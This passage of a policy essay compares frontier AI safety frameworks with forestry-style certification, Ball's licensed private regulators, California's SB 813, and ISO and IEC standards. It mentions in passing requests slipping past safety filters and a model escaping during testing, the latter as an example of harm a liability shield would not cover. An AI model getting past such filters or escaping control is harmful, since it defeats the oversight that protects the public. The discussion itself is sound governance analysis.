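The EU Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such a small group is relatively easy for the law to keep track of. One team of inspectors could visit every leading developer, so a government might not need the chain of certifiers and accreditors that the FSC uses. But having so few potential clients makes it harder for private evaluators to stay independent. If clients pay similar fees, a certifier with 200 of them loses 0.5% of its income when one leaves, while an AI evaluator with five loses 20%.

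Developers also lack a label that helps them charge more. Some shoppers pay extra for certified coffee, and a supermarket can tell its suppliers to get certified or lose the contract. Roberts and Ziosi note that AI developers sell to customers in many sectors, so no one group of customers has much power to demand a certificate. Ball is more optimistic and thinks developers selling to regulated industries may value a certificate more than they fear an ordinary fine. That is plausible for risks the customer would bear itself. A bank might pay more for a model less likely to leak account details, but it has little reason to pay more for one less likely to help a stranger make a virus.

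Measuring results is harder still. ISEAL's members have to study their own effects, which is difficult even for forests, where trees can be counted. An AI safety framework is meant to prevent catastrophes, but these usually don't happen under a bad framework either, so their absence is weak evidence that a framework works.

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that developers each have less than a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If it relied only on their record, it would need about 300 company-years without a catastrophe, because a 1% annual risk has a 5% chance of producing none over that period (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). With ten developers, that would take 30 years, and the models would have changed greatly long before then.

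Regulators can instead look at more frequent events, such as near misses or dangerous requests that get past a filter, but they then have to estimate how much these matter for the real risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to know. A demand like ISEAL's would therefore produce much weaker evidence in AI than in forestry.

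### Secrecy and speed

The FSC can publish its rules in full without giving illegal loggers much help. A developer that published exactly how its filter recognises dangerous questions could help people get round it, and publishing some evidence about how AI speeds up research could help competitors. These risks are a serious obstacle to open reviews of safeguards, but a weaker excuse for keeping the rules themselves secret. A developer gives away nothing dangerous by admitting that it has dropped a promise, or by asking for comments on the wording of a threshold that it will publish anyway.

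The more familiar objection is that AI companies revise their policies too quickly for ISEAL's procedures. ISEAL reviews its code every four years. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, each about a month after the last. A 60-day consultation on one version would still have been open when the next took effect.

Procedures, however, go out of date more slowly than content. According to GovAI, the February revision replaced a threshold for AI research. The old threshold was a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely, and the new one is a model that could compress two years of progress into one. A four-year cycle could not keep up with such changes. But a rule requiring developers to give notice before weakening a commitment would have made sense in 2023 and would still make sense in 2028.

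Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a certificate for a particular model may lose its value soon after it is issued, because developers keep changing the model, and that certifying the organisation may be more useful. This favours ISEAL's focus on how an organisation works. Developers would still need a wider fast route for urgent changes than ISEAL's. It could, for example, let a company tighten a safeguard immediately but require a wait before loosening one.

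### Licensed private regulators

Ball's proposal comes closest to recreating ISEAL's oversight of standard-setters with legal force. A legislature would create a commission to license private regulators. Each regulator would write its own safety and security standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part and which regulator to use. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

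The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Nor would it cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escaped during testing. The commission would also audit the regulators, and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations.

Ball drew on an earlier proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. At the time, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI.

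The best argument for this design is that it rewards developers for joining, which a safety label does not. A developer that stayed out of Ball's scheme would face the courts without protection, whereas an organisation loses little by staying out of ISEAL. Competing regulators could also try different methods, including AI agents that monitor developers. Ball thinks this would work better than leaving judges and juries to set standards one lawsuit at a time, and points out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company.

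Its main weakness is that regulators would have a reason to be lenient, because they would compete for a handful of clients. Ball's safeguard is that if a regulator loses its licence, all its clients lose their legal protection, so a careful developer would avoid a regulator with a poor reputation. The threat might not be credible in such a small industry. If three of the five largest developers used the same regulator, revoking its licence over the conduct of one would expose all three to lawsuits. The commission might well hesitate to do that, and the regulator would know it. Until a lenient regulator lost its licence, it would probably be cheaper and less trouble for developers to use.

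Ball accepts that independence would be a problem, because much of the expertise would have to come from the AI industry. The suggested remedies include making staff sell their shares in developers and limiting the proportion who have worked for one. Another difficulty is who pays after a disaster. In one variant, the full protection would apply only below a threshold of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. That would keep developers liable for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, but it would also reduce the reward for joining.

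### What California enacted

California considered a scheme much like Ball's and passed a far weaker one. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill originally gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system if a private regulator designated by the Attorney General had certified the system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's wording, shows that legislators removed the immunity. One version would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, but legislators later dropped that too.

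The bill's sponsors then planned a state commission of industry experts, academics and public officials that would write voluntary safety standards, as they said in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Under the version analysed in the California Assembly's *SB 813*, auditors could have assessed a system against an "advanced safety standard" as well as against state law. This would have given California common rules written by somebody other than a developer, somewhat like the FSC's. The legislature removed the commission and its standards from the bill on 24 August 2026. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the cuts but still considered a Californian system for approving verifiers premature.

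Governor Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove them, considering factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and those that do get no immunity, although a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out certain audits from then on.

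Like ISEAL's rules, SB 813 governs the organizations that set criteria, but it covers much less. Each verifier will choose its own metrics and methods, and the state will decide whether the verifier is fit to do so. Verifiers must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. If they redact anything, they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. But the law does not require them to consult the public about their methods, and two verifiers could judge the same developer by very different criteria.

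It also lets a verifier accept a market-rate fee from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious kind of pressure, but the verifier will still want next year's contract. Developers' money can be hard to avoid even without a fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, covered by credits that OpenAI had paid for.

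Demand for verifiers may come from other states. Illinois has enacted SB 315, a bill on annual independent audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license verifiers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would bring independent verification into federal law, and Fathom (2026) called it the most complete federal plan so far. Fathom (2026) also welcomed the roadmap for California's new AI laws that Newsom published on 18 November, saying that it reflected many of Fathom's recommendations. Verifiers are therefore likely to be in place before anyone has agreed on a common standard for them to use.

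### Formal standards bodies

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) could write such a standard. They already have agreed procedures for drafting, commenting on, voting on and revising standards, which ISEAL had to build. Their joint committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Governments know how to refer to their standards in law, and certifiers know how to audit against them. Under the AI Act, companies that follow certain European standards will be presumed to comply with the law, and some of those standards will come directly from ISO and IEC.

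Roberts and Ziosi nevertheless conclude that these bodies should leave the newest issues to others. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to write, and the process depends on consensus, which hardly exists on questions such as how to test for a dangerous ability. ISO and IEC have faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi think even these are slow compared with the pace of AI, and warn that the reduced scrutiny they involve makes it easier for companies to control the result.

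Taking part also requires a lot of time and money. One interviewee contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards for large technology companies with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Each country has one vote, so multinational companies can influence more than one vote by placing staff on several national committees. Attempts to include more people have sometimes slowed the process further, because newcomers reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. Interviewees also said that some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent.

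The study proposes that formal bodies standardise well-established practices, mostly procedures and management, and work with more agile organisations that write detailed technical specifications. These could include government AI safety institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which produces benchmarks. For example, a formal standard might require a developer to test a model thoroughly before release, while a safety institute would specify the tests and update them every few months.

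Formal bodies such as ISO can help push AI developers to write good safety standards, because governments and certifiers already rely on these bodies. Without a push, developers have less reason to write good standards than internet companies had, since most AI safety standards protect other people. The internet's engineers did very well without ISO, which tried to write internet standards but lost out to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer and more flexible organisation. But companies wanted those standards because their computers could not have communicated without them.

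For safety frameworks, this division would handle deleted promises quite well, because changelogs, redlines, notice periods and clear responsibilities are old ideas that a formal body could standardise without settling any new scientific question. Its main weakness is that newer organisations, whose procedures are less settled, would decide the central question of how dangerous a model may be before the developer has to stop. An industry group could then write the decisive technical details, which would benefit from the formal standard's reputation. ISEAL-style rules might be most useful here, because safety institutes and industry groups would be writing rules for others.

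The study is a less certain guide to catastrophic risk because its case study was fairness in language models. Countries disagree about what fairness requires, and one interviewee said that a rule used in the United States would be illegal in Britain. Countries would probably agree more easily that a model should not help anyone build a biological weapon, though they might still disagree about how small the chance of that has to be.

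### Combining frameworks with risk management standards

A common standard could also borrow its content from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards, including a general guide for any organisation (ISO 31000), its counterpart for AI, and a standard for medical devices.

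The frameworks were often vague about things that are basic in the standards. Companies seldom explained why they had chosen a threshold or how uncertain they were about it. They also left unclear how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of real harm. For example, if a model passes three tests for cyberattacks and fails two, a reader may not be able to tell how the company combines the results. It is also unclear whether a level such as OpenAI's "High" means the same amount of risk in different areas, such as biology and cybersecurity.

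A medical device company may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only if it has systematically examined how the differences between the two devices could create hazards. Some AI developers also compare a new model with earlier ones to decide how much testing it needs. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether these developers examine the differences as carefully.

The frameworks were better in other respects. Several use quick tests that trigger a fuller assessment if the results look worrying, a feature rarely found in general risk standards. Some provide for outsiders to attack the safeguards, or give the model extra tools during testing to reflect how people will use it. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining these features with the discipline of the older standards.

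This is probably the most practical of the designs because much of the text already exists. Auditors could ask better questions, and a developer would have to justify its thresholds instead of just announcing them. The older standards' requirement to keep improving a framework's effectiveness is also stronger than a promise to keep updating it.

The main weakness is that the older standards work largely because of data that AI developers do not have. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that figure because they can test components many times and learn from a long record of accidents. An AI developer that wrote a similar number into its framework would mostly be guessing. Outsiders could challenge the number more easily than a vague description, but an auditor could not confirm it.

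ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001 also share a weakness, because both let each organisation choose its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could follow ISO 31000 carefully and still delete its own promise to pause.
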